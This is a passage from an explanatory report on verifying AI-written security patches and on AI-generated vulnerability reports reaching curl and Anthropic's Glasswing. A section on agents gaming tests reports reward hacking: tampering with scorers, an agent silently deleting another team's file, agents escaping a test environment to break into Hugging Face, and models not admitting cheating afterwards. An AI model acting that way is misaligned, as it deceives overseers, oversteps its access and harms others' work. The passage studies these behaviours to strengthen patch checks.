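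DARPA also forbade some ways of finding flaws. A system could have compared the contest's code with the public version of the same project to locate the planted flaws, or carried a model that worked as a lookup table of projects and their flaws. Either method could produce valid PoVs without showing that the system could find flaws in unfamiliar code. The referee could not detect these methods from the PoVs, so DARPA planned to monitor the systems and keep records for an audit.

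### How much freedom a passed check leaves

A check certifies only the property it tests. To accept a result safely, people must still trust its maker to the extent that the maker can add behaviour the check does not cover.

A PoV in AIxCC left its maker little room to add anything unnoticed, because the referee ran the bytes on an isolated copy of the software and nobody had to install them. A patch, by contrast, becomes part of the program and runs on users' computers with all the program's permissions. More tests can narrow what a patch's maker could add unnoticed, but they cannot rule out behaviour that depends on a secret.

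In the Cyber Grand Challenge, people designed these additions and programmed their systems to make them. A system built on a language model may find a shortcut that its developers did not plan.

### AI agents that game their tests

An AI agent is reward hacking when it exploits a weakness in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, lists how often 20 models did this on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

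Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A patch that stops a crash by removing a feature would be similar, because it would meet the target but harm people whose needs the check did not measure.

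*When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* is the experiment closest to patching. Four models had to write code for a simple sorting task and pass a set of tests. When the researchers made the task impossible, the agents often gamed the tests, even when the instructions prohibited it. Most software flaws can be repaired, so this experiment is harsher than ordinary patching. But an agent that cannot find the repair is in much the same position, and 67 of the 213 difficult repair tasks in *PatchBench* were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

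Clear instructions reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks with three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models appeared to pass 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest warning cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed by cheating, and warnings made four models cheat more.

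Many of those agents looked up published answers or searched the testing system for them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents went further, escaping a test environment and breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for answers to a security evaluation.

AIxCC offered fewer such opportunities. Its systems had restricted internet access, and the referee rebuilt each patched program itself. Any tampering with the tests through a patch had to appear in the diff, where a file check could catch it. Changes that satisfy the tests but defeat their purpose are more relevant to patching, but none of these studies measured how often agents make them when repairing flaws. Gray Swan's percentages are therefore not estimates of the share of dishonest patches.

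A maintainer also cannot rely on asking the agent whether it cheated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI tested on security tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI's staff therefore read the records of the runs before publishing capability results.

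## Stronger checks on patches and what each one adds

If an outside referee runs the checks on a patch, maintainers do not have to rely on the agent's report of the results. The referee's results can still be misleading, because a proof of vulnerability (PoV) can stop working for reasons unrelated to any repair.

### Did the patch stop the attack?

A two-sided test runs the same proof of vulnerability (PoV) three times. The PoV must work on the original program, fail on the patched one, and work again after the tester removes the patch. The third run shows that the test setup still worked. Without it, if the test script for the palindrome detector started connecting to the wrong port, the 128 As would never arrive, nothing would crash, and the patch would appear to work.

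*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in a system that learns rules from past security repairs, searches other programs for similar mistakes, and tries to exploit and patch them. The system wrote patches for 23 flaws, with a median of eight changed lines, and all 23 passed.

Several details weaken that result. Eleven of the flaws came from an independent project, OpenAI's Python library, and the other 12 from two exercises. The study's list of scanned projects records no runtime evidence for any finding in that library, which is hard to reconcile with 11 working PoVs. The patching agent also copied out the test results itself, and the researchers did not rerun the tests. Wu and colleagues call this stage a prototype and leave open whether the patches are complete, whether they break anything else, and whether maintainers would accept them.

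They also say that the test stops a broken build from passing as a repair. It does if the build stays broken after the patch is removed. But if the patch itself prevents the program from starting, the PoV fails with the patch and works without it, as it would for a good repair.

A referee can close much of this gap by recording three outcomes instead of two. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) classifies each run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A failed build, a missing harness or a timeout is inconclusive and earns the patch no credit. A PoV counts as blocked only if it runs on the patched program without causing the harmful effect.

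### More inputs

Replaying many PoVs against a patch can reveal that it blocks only one of them. During the AIxCC final, each system had only the PoVs it had found. According to Zhang and colleagues, Theori and 42-b3yond-6ug replayed every PoV they had, Shellphish up to 20 per flaw, Trail of Bits up to 15 per sanitizer, Fuzzing Brain at most five, and Lacrosse one. Team Atlanta used one while writing a patch and all of them before submitting it.

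Building the patched program can take longer than running the inputs. Wireshark took about eight minutes to build on a 128-core machine. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and the build used most of that time. The system failed to patch one Wireshark flaw that one of its agents later repaired in the laboratory.

Fuzzing can find new inputs for testing patches. One method is to fuzz the original program, starting from a known PoV, and replay any new crashing inputs on each patch. Wang and colleagues did this for 12 hours per flaw, or 2,136 hours for their 178 flaws. For the three tools that produced most of the patches, between 12% and 17% of the patches that had passed the original PoV and the tests failed on the new inputs.

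The other method is to fuzz the patched program, which can also reveal crashes that the patch introduced. Two AIxCC finalists did this. Shellphish fuzzed for five minutes. Fuzzing Brain fuzzed for 25 seconds, and only on patches for which it had no PoV.

A short fuzzing run without a crash is weak evidence that a patch works. Zhang and colleagues fuzzed the unpatched contest programs for up to six hours, using 16 processor cores per harness. Over three runs, the fuzzers triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Starting from a working PoV makes the search easier, but five minutes is still short, especially for Java.

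All 11 of Shellphish's counted patches were accurate, but this does not show that fuzzing is enough. The score could be luck. If each patch had an independent 84% chance of counting as accurate, which was Team Atlanta's rate, a system would still get 11 out of 11 about 14% of the time. Shellphish also used other filters, including a language model's review, and nobody measured how it would have done without fuzzing. Both the fuzzer and the organisers' checks could have missed an error such as wrong colours in an image.

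Extra inputs can also make a good patch appear to fail. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a study of crashes in the Linux kernel, describes patches that repaired the reported flaw but let the same input reach a different, older one. Someone has to examine the new crash before rejecting the patch.

### Attacking each patch

A fuzzer mostly makes small changes to inputs, while a human attacker can read a patch and look for what it missed. Iranmanesh and colleagues give an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write one level above the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path began with the chosen folder's path.

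The check compared characters and ignored where a folder's name ended. If the user chose `/tmp/x/target`, a file for `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` passed because its path begins with the same characters, and the library would write it into a neighbouring folder. More than nine years later, the developers fixed this by including the slash after `target` in the comparison.

P2Patch uses two AI agents to look for such gaps:

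1. The exploiter receives a description of the flaw and writes a PoV.
2. The patcher changes the program until the referee finds that the PoV no longer works.
3. The exploiter attacks the patched program, looking for another way to trigger the same flaw.
4. If the referee confirms the new PoV, the patch must block that one too. The exploiter then attacks again, for up to four rounds.

The system reverts any change the exploiter makes to the program or the patcher makes to the PoVs, so neither agent can succeed by tampering.

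The researchers tested P2Patch on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, using the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In 41 of the 101 runs, the exploiter got past a patch that had already blocked the first PoV. Some of the exploiter's 68 successful attacks may have been minor variations, since the referee did not check that each used a different route. With three other models, the exploiter succeeded in 31% to 47% of runs.

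To measure the finished patches, the researchers wrote PoVs that neither agent saw. These covered 324 routes that the developers' own repairs had closed and 66 that those repairs had left open. The table gives the average share of these PoVs that a patch blocked:

| Method | Routes the developers closed | Routes the developers left open |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, without a PoV | 78.1% | 42.1% |
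| With the first PoV | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With attacks on each patch | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The gains from the first PoV alone could have been due to chance, but those from the later attacks were statistically significant. The full method cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for one attempt. The right-hand column covers the 40 flaws where the researchers showed that the official repair left a gap. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps.

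Starting from one PoV can also make a patch too narrow. For one flaw, the patcher focused on the route used in the first PoV and produced a less complete patch than the agent that had received no PoV. The exploiter could not find a way around the patch, so the later rounds did not help.

The percentages in the table measure only security. P2Patch also ran each project's tests, and two people reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks. With GPT-5.6-luna, 92 patches reached this review and the reviewers rejected 26. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe their method as bounded testing rather than proof. Another attacker might still succeed even if the exploiter finds nothing.

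### Finding the cause

A successful attack shows that a patch is incomplete but not where the mistake is. Kumushi, Wang and colleagues' system, therefore looks for the likely cause before writing a patch. It fuzzes the program to turn one PoV into many, then records which functions run before each crash. It adds to these the functions that source-code analysis links to the crash.

Kumushi scores each function by combining different kinds of evidence. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores from two kinds, the combined score is

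1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂).

For example, a function might score 0.85 because it appears in the crash report's stack trace and 0.95 because it handled the memory involved. Its combined score is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925. A language model receives the 20 highest-scoring functions, adjusted to include a range of source files, and writes the patch.

Codex and Kumushi wrote different patches for the same flaw in libsndfile, a library for audio files. Some WAV files store sound in blocks. After a short header, the data in each block should fill a whole number of groups, each with four bytes per channel. A malformed file can break this rule and make the decoder write past the end of a buffer. Codex worked out the rule but dropped it after reading more code, and put guards around the individual writes instead. Kumushi made the library reject the file as soon as it read the incorrect block size.

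The human raters rejected fewer of Kumushi's plausible patches than of Codex's, but that difference could be due to chance. They also preferred Kumushi's patches for flaws that both systems had patched, which is stronger evidence that its patches are better, since chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. However, Kumushi's instructions included guidance on writing good patches that Codex did not receive, so the search for the cause may not fully explain the result. Language model use cost an average of $4.02 per flaw for Kumushi and $0.86 for Codex.

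The method can fail when the mistake is far from the crash. In one mruby flaw, the compiler produced faulty instructions that crashed the program only later. Kumushi's evidence did not lead back to the compiler, and the system added a guard at the crash site. Codex wrote its own tool to inspect the instructions and found the mistake.

People still have to check whether a patch repairs the cause. Wang and colleagues report 16 minutes per patch, so three raters would need a combined 244 hours to judge all 305 plausible patches from the two systems. A program could instead flag patches that change only functions in the stack trace, but it would also flag many good patches, because about 60% of repairs changed such a function in earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite.

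### A language model as judge

A language model can review a patch much faster than a person. It reads the patch, the surrounding code and the report of the flaw, sometimes with a list of requirements or the developers' own repair, and gives a verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that three AIxCC finalists used language models to judge patches. Team Atlanta's model checked whether a patch addressed the cause of the flaw and followed the planned repair. Shellphish's model checked every patch for superficial repairs and side effects, while Fuzzing Brain's made the same checks only on patches written without a proof of vulnerability.

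LLM judges can find problems that tests miss. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge given a list of requirements for each bug rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests reproducing the bug. Its reasons included unrepaired causes, new bugs and poor coding style. It also mistakenly cited compilation errors for five patches that had compiled and passed the tests.

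*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a judge that decided which patches were worth showing to engineers. In a trial it correctly rejected 72 unacceptable patches and wrongly rejected 11 acceptable ones. Those figures do not show how many bad patches it let through. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, people compared agents' patches with the developers' repairs for 79 kernel bugs, and the judge agreed with them about 90% of the time.

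A judge with 90% accuracy could help a maintainer considerably. Suppose 40 out of 100 plausible patches are wrong, roughly the rate in the AIxCC experiment. If the judge is right about 90% of the good patches and 90% of the wrong ones, it accepts 54 good patches and four wrong ones. The share of wrong patches falls from 40% to about 7%, but the judge also rejects six good patches.

That advantage shrinks if a system keeps submitting patches until the judge accepts one. If each wrong patch has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that the judge accepts at least one of ten wrong patches is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

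Relying on a judge also requires a kind of trust that the contests had avoided. Anyone can rerun a PoV and see the result, but a person has to review the patch again to check a judge's verdict. If the same model writes and judges a patch, it may repeat its misunderstanding. The patch's text may also mislead the judge, for example if it includes a false comment that another function has already checked the length.

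Maintainers can reduce this problem by asking the judge for an input on which the patch should fail, then running the patched program on that input. The exploiter in P2Patch works this way. A mistaken objection then wastes some computing time but does not cause a good patch to be rejected. Maintainers must still trust the judge's approvals, because it may find no such input even when one exists.

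### Comparing old and new behaviour

To detect a wrong colour or a rewritten link, a referee has to compare the program's output on ordinary inputs with the correct output. Checking only for crashes would miss these errors.

Shen and colleagues compared each patched program with one that contained a reference repair. To pass, the patched program had to run the ordinary inputs without a sanitizer report, produce the same results as the reference program and pass that program's unit tests, which check small parts of the software. They report that even the most thorough checks by AIxCC teams did not compare results in this way.

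The comparison depends on a good reference patch. Shen and colleagues audited the developers' patches and found that some had not removed the cause of the flaw and many included unrelated changes. They discarded the tasks with incomplete repairs and removed the unrelated changes from the others. A maintainer with a new flaw has no reference patch, and would have little need for an agent's patch if one existed.

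The referee can sometimes compare the patched program with the original instead. It runs the original with a sanitizer, keeps the inputs that cause no error, and requires the patched program to give the same results on them. For the palindrome detector, this excludes the 65-letter line that overflows the buffer without a crash. With suitable inputs, the comparison would catch the wrong colours in libavif and the step limit in PDFBox.

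The referee has to ignore harmless differences, such as the time printed in a log. Other differences are changes the patch is meant to make. The original plexus-utils wrote `../escape.txt` without any sanitizer error, so a correct patch would fail the comparison on that file. Someone who knows what the library should do has to approve the difference.

### Proving a patch correct

All these methods test a limited number of inputs or depend on a reviewer's judgement. Formal methods try to prove a property for every input. Some repair tools go a small way towards this by rerunning a static analyser on the patched code. Hu and colleagues describe RLFixer, which reruns a leak detector to check that its warning has gone, but this shows only that the detector no longer reports a problem.

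ExtractFix, another tool they describe, uses an SMT solver to check security conditions. An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, and can often establish that none exist. For the palindrome detector, let n be the number of bytes read and i the position of a byte written to the buffer, counting from zero. A write outside the original program's buffer requires

0 ≤ i < n, n ≤ 128 and i ≥ 64.

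The solver can return n = 65 and i = 64, the index of the 65th byte. The repair changes the second condition to n ≤ 64. No values then satisfy all the conditions, so no message can cause this read to write past the end of the buffer.

The condition i ≥ 64 is a small specification, because it defines what must not happen. For buffer errors, nearly the same rule works in every program. Zheng and colleagues define an access as wrong if its memory addresses start before the buffer or end after it. CodeMechanic can only insert guards that enforce this rule. An unrestricted agent had stopped a crash in a video decoder by changing how the harness reserved memory, which left the faulty library unchanged. CodeMechanic does not try to fix flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, because ordinary programs rarely have a reliable way to check for this.

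A proof about memory does not rule out a patch that makes the program do nothing. Showing that a patch changes only what it should also requires a proof that the patched program gives the same result as the original on every input the original handled correctly. DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme sought very small repairs to old binaries, with proofs that the repairs preserved the software's other functions. The proof can be difficult even for a short patch, because a value it changes may affect code throughout a large program.

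For a buffer overflow, the memory rule defines much of what "correctly" means. For other flaws, the developers have to write down what they intended, and they can get it wrong. The 2016 repair to plexus-utils enforced a precise rule, that each file's path must begin with the path of the chosen folder. A proof could have shown that the code obeyed that rule even though the library still wrote files into `target_EVIL`.

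In most projects, the developers' intentions are spread across tests, documentation, old discussions and behavior that users rely on. Writing a specification from these could take far longer than fixing one flaw, so proofs are most practical for narrow properties that many programs share.

The table is an assessment of which errors each check can catch. It leaves out a lack of domain knowledge, which can lead to any of the errors listed. It adds behaviour that a patch's maker has hidden behind a secret.

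| Check | Cause left in place | Only one route blocked | Ordinary behaviour changed | New bug added | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided test with one PoV | No | No | No | No | No |
| Many PoVs | If one still works | If one uses another route | No | If a PoV triggers it | No |
| Fuzzing the patched program | If it finds a crash | If it finds another route | No | If it causes a crash or sanitizer report | Almost never |
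| Attacks on each patch | If an attack succeeds | If an attack succeeds | Only through the project's tests | Only through the project's tests | Almost never |
| Expert review | Usually | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Language model as judge | Often, with errors | Often, with errors | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Comparison of behaviour | Rarely | Rarely | If an input exposes it | If it changes a result | Almost never |
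| Formal proof | If the specification covers it | If the specification covers it | If the specification covers it | If the specification covers it | If the specification covers it |

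## Machine-made reports and patches in real software projects

AIxCC's referee could judge hundreds of submissions because the organisers had supplied the harnesses, planted most of the flaws and written repairs for them. When a machine reports a flaw to a real project, a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to judge the report. The maintainer must also decide whether the flaw could hurt anyone, which the referee did not have to do.

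### Unknown flaws from the AIxCC final

Every finalist found at least one flaw that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 of these flaws in 10 open-source projects, with patches for 12, while DARPA had announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java. Neither source explains the difference, but the organisers may have confirmed more flaws after DARPA published its figures on 8 August 2025, about a month after the scored round. Zhang and colleagues worked later, from the full competition database.

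Kudu Dynamics coordinated the reports to maintainers with the security company ADALogics and OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security reviews of open-source software. Zhang and colleagues left out the details because attackers could exploit any unpatched flaw. The maintainers of one C project had already found and patched their flaw independently.

Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues say how many patches maintainers adopted. The 12 patches had passed the contest's checks, but a patch for an unplanted flaw could pass by stopping a single PoV. Maintainers may have rejected or rewritten some of the 12.

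### What $152 per task leaves out

DARPA put the average cost per competition task at about $152. It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA did not define a task or list the costs it included.

DARPA's figure of $152 per task is hard to match with what the teams spent. At $152 per challenge, seven teams working on 53 challenges would have spent about $56,000 in total. But Zhang and colleagues report that Team Atlanta alone used 87% of its $85,000 computing budget and 59% of its $50,000 language model budget, or about $103,000. DARPA must have divided the work into smaller tasks or left out part of the cost.

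Team Atlanta spent an average of about $2,400 on each of its 43 credited PoVs, including patches. That may still be cheap for a flaw in important software, but the figure excludes two years of engineering, the harnesses the organisers provided, and the time maintainers need to deal with the results. The comparison with bounties is also uneven, because a company pays a bounty only for a report it accepts, whereas a system could spend money on a task and find nothing.

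### Reports with no working proof

The curl project maintains a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. AIxCC used curl in five challenges. curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project was receiving three or four security reports a week. A team of seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Several maintainers could spend anything from hours to days on one report, and most reports did not identify a security problem.

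AI had made it easy to write false reports that took a long time to dismiss. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examined one that attributed a crash that did not happen to a function that did not exist. The report also included an invented session with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, and made-up values for the processor's registers. The referee in the Cyber Grand Challenge final read register values from its own computer, but a maintainer who receives them as pasted text has to check whether they are real.

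According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and open-source software, Stenberg added a form that required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better but did not end the problem.

curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. The bounty had made false reports worth trying, because a reporter could earn money from a lucky one and lost nothing on the rest. AIxCC at least deducted something for wrong submissions. The change also removed a reward for useful work: *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cites a news report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

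Another approach is to require proof with the initial report. The rules of Anthropic's own bug bounty require reporters to validate every vulnerability and supply a working proof of concept, the usual term outside the contests for a demonstration like a PoV. The company may close theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI. The reporter then has to make the failure happen, and the company can start by running the demonstration instead of debating whether the claim is possible.

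curl's current policy puts more weight on readable reports. The project tells reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. It also publishes every report, valid or not, after dealing with it.

### Accurate reports that still take hours

By October 2026, false reports were no longer curl's main difficulty. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) described AI-assisted reports as typically accurate, although much too wordy. But his newsletter of 24 October reported about 10 new ones a day, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier.

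A better report can take longer to assess. A maintainer can reject a claim about a nonexistent function after searching the code for it, but if the function exists and the program does misbehave, someone has to work out whether an attacker could benefit.

Stenberg says AI is good at finding bugs but weak at understanding their security context. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complains about AI models that combine curl's many options in ways no real program is likely to use. Some of these combinations fail every time, so a programmer who tried one would notice at once. In such a case, a reproducer (an input or script that repeats the failure) would work without showing a danger to users.

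AIxCC avoided this judgement by supplying the harnesses, so a system could not score points by inventing a strange way to use the software. Someone reporting a bug in curl can do this by writing a new test program.

Confirmed flaws create more work for maintainers. The curl project published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, which came six weeks after the previous one instead of the usual eight. Stenberg prepared 55 separate patches to apply the fixes to three older versions.

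On 26 October curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, keeping only more serious ones private. More than 90% of recent reports were below high severity. Stenberg wanted more people to help assess reports and check fixes. He had noticed that whenever curl announced a set of flaws, researchers used AI to look for anything the fixes had missed, and he preferred that they do this before the release.

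Handling a flaw in public gives attackers slightly longer to exploit it before users receive the repair. Stenberg accepted this for minor flaws because the team could not keep up otherwise. Rejecting reports of such flaws would not have worked, because a reporter can appeal if a project refuses to issue a real vulnerability an identifier in the public catalogue CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

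Stenberg (2026) describes the new system in *Scrutinize our assessments*. Maintainers label each claim for assessment, and anyone may comment. If the maintainers find no meaningful security risk, they treat the problem as an ordinary bug. A reporter with a convincing argument can have the decision reopened.

### How many reports curl confirmed

Anthropic offers a free service, OSS Scanner, which uses its models to search open-source projects that sign up. One of curl's maintainers enrolled the project, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) says each claim came with a reproducer and many came with a suggested patch. Anthropic rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low in its analysis. The email also included reports of 23 ordinary bugs.

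This was close to a complete AIxCC submission, with a description, a proof and often a repair. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had published 34 of the reports within days. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, but had not yet assessed the other nine.

Two earlier batches had similar results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The security company AISLE sent curl 29 reports in August. Six became published vulnerabilities, according to Fort (2026) in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

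| Source of the reports | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 6 (21%) |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 25 assessed out of 45 | 6 (24%) |

curl's maintainers therefore confirmed about one report in five or one in four. In the AIxCC final, 84% of the counted PoVs were accurate, but they only had to reproduce a crash. curl's lower rate reflects a stricter question as well as any errors by the models. Experts and tools have also searched curl very thoroughly, so a less tested project might confirm a larger share.

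AISLE's result also illustrates that a failed search is weak evidence that no flaws remain. The day before Stenberg announced AISLE's 29 reports, he wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had returned an empty list.

### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, to find and repair flaws. The company also searched open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, which gave these totals for 2 November:

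| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, possibly with false positives | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

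Six outside firms review the findings. They reproduce each problem, judge whether it is a real flaw and how serious it is, and write a report. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), someone also checks whether a repair already exists. Anthropic skips the independent review for some findings, including those for maintainers who ask to receive everything. Reports sent without that review made up 63% of the total by November.

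A separate ledger lists 7,349 findings. Anthropic first publishes only a hash of each finding, a short code computed from its full details, including a hash of the PoV. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A matching hash shows that the record hasn't changed since Anthropic computed the original, but not that the finding is true.

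In November Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reviewed the ledger. Poireault (2026) gives the breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*: 217 findings marked fixed, 4,866 others reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Poireault calls the first three groups validated, which overstates the checking because most of the reports had gone out without independent review.

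Garrity concluded that repairs had stalled, because the number of findings marked fixed had risen by only 15 since September. But Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings in September, according to Garrity's own review that month, and 629 in November, an increase of 208. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the 217 findings marked fixed are only the patched ones that also have that status in the ledger. Anthropic keeps most details of a finding hidden until its disclosure period ends, which may explain why the ledger lags behind the dashboard.

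Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by the dashboard's count, up from 6% in May. The May figure comes from the 97 patches for 1,596 reports that Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. More than 4,400 reports still had no known patch, though maintainers had received many of them only recently.

Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the magazine published Poireault's article. In May the company had explained the low number of patches by saying that many reports were still recent, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

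#### What counts as a valid finding

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. They had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic gave priority to those that looked most serious. VulnCheck argues that curl's rejections put the 94.2% figure in question, but the two results measure different things, because almost all of curl's 45 candidates were minor.

The firms also use a broader definition of success. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. A maintainer could therefore agree that the bug is real and still close the report. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

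The models also tended to overstate severity. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Duplicates were a further burden, because a maintainer has to read both reports before discovering that they describe the same flaw. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them. The dashboard's count of direct reports for November was 3,225. Anthropic says the total fell because many findings turned out to duplicate others it had reported, and because it had withdrawn some.

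### Whether a proof and a patch save work

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human validation as the bottleneck. By then, Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed about 6,000. OSS Scanner lets willing maintainers check candidates themselves. Garrity objects that this shifts the work onto the people Glasswing had promised to help.

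A patch may save maintainers less work than its high value in AIxCC's scoring implied. Stenberg says the curl team can usually fix a flaw quickly once it has confirmed it, but spends more time understanding the report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability. A convincing explanation of who could exploit the flaw, and how, might save such a project more time than a patch.

In 2025, curl's team drafted patches with reporters partly to make sure they understood the problem. Maintainers who receive a finished patch still need to understand the problem, because many machine-written patches that pass every test are wrong. Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand the changes their AI agents wrote. After a steep rise in AI-assisted contributions, curl limited everyone to two open proposals at a time.

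Organisations that repair their own software report better results. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used another Anthropic product, Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes how the tool drafts a patch for each validated finding for a person to inspect and approve. Anthropic sells these tools, and its figures are counts of patches rather than hours saved, but they suggest such patches are useful where paid staff can review them.

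Checking findings carefully before reporting them may also help volunteers. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search called KIberschutz, which checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before contacting a maintainer. KIberblick says that projects have repaired 80% of its 120 findings, compared with 12% on Anthropic's dashboard. The checking takes time and so limits the number of reports, which may partly explain the higher share, since a maintainer can finish reading eight reports sooner than 45.

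Stenberg does not want the reports to stop. He argues that ignoring real flaws because an AI found them would leave curl's users exposed. He also argues that others would probably have found and reported the same problems if his project had not asked Anthropic for a scan.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. The credits pay for more work by the models, so they will relieve maintainers only if those organisations also supply people to review the results. Maintainers may also soon have less time to prepare repairs. People who find a flaw usually keep it private for up to 90 days while maintainers fix it, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day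 period for serious flaws from January 2027.
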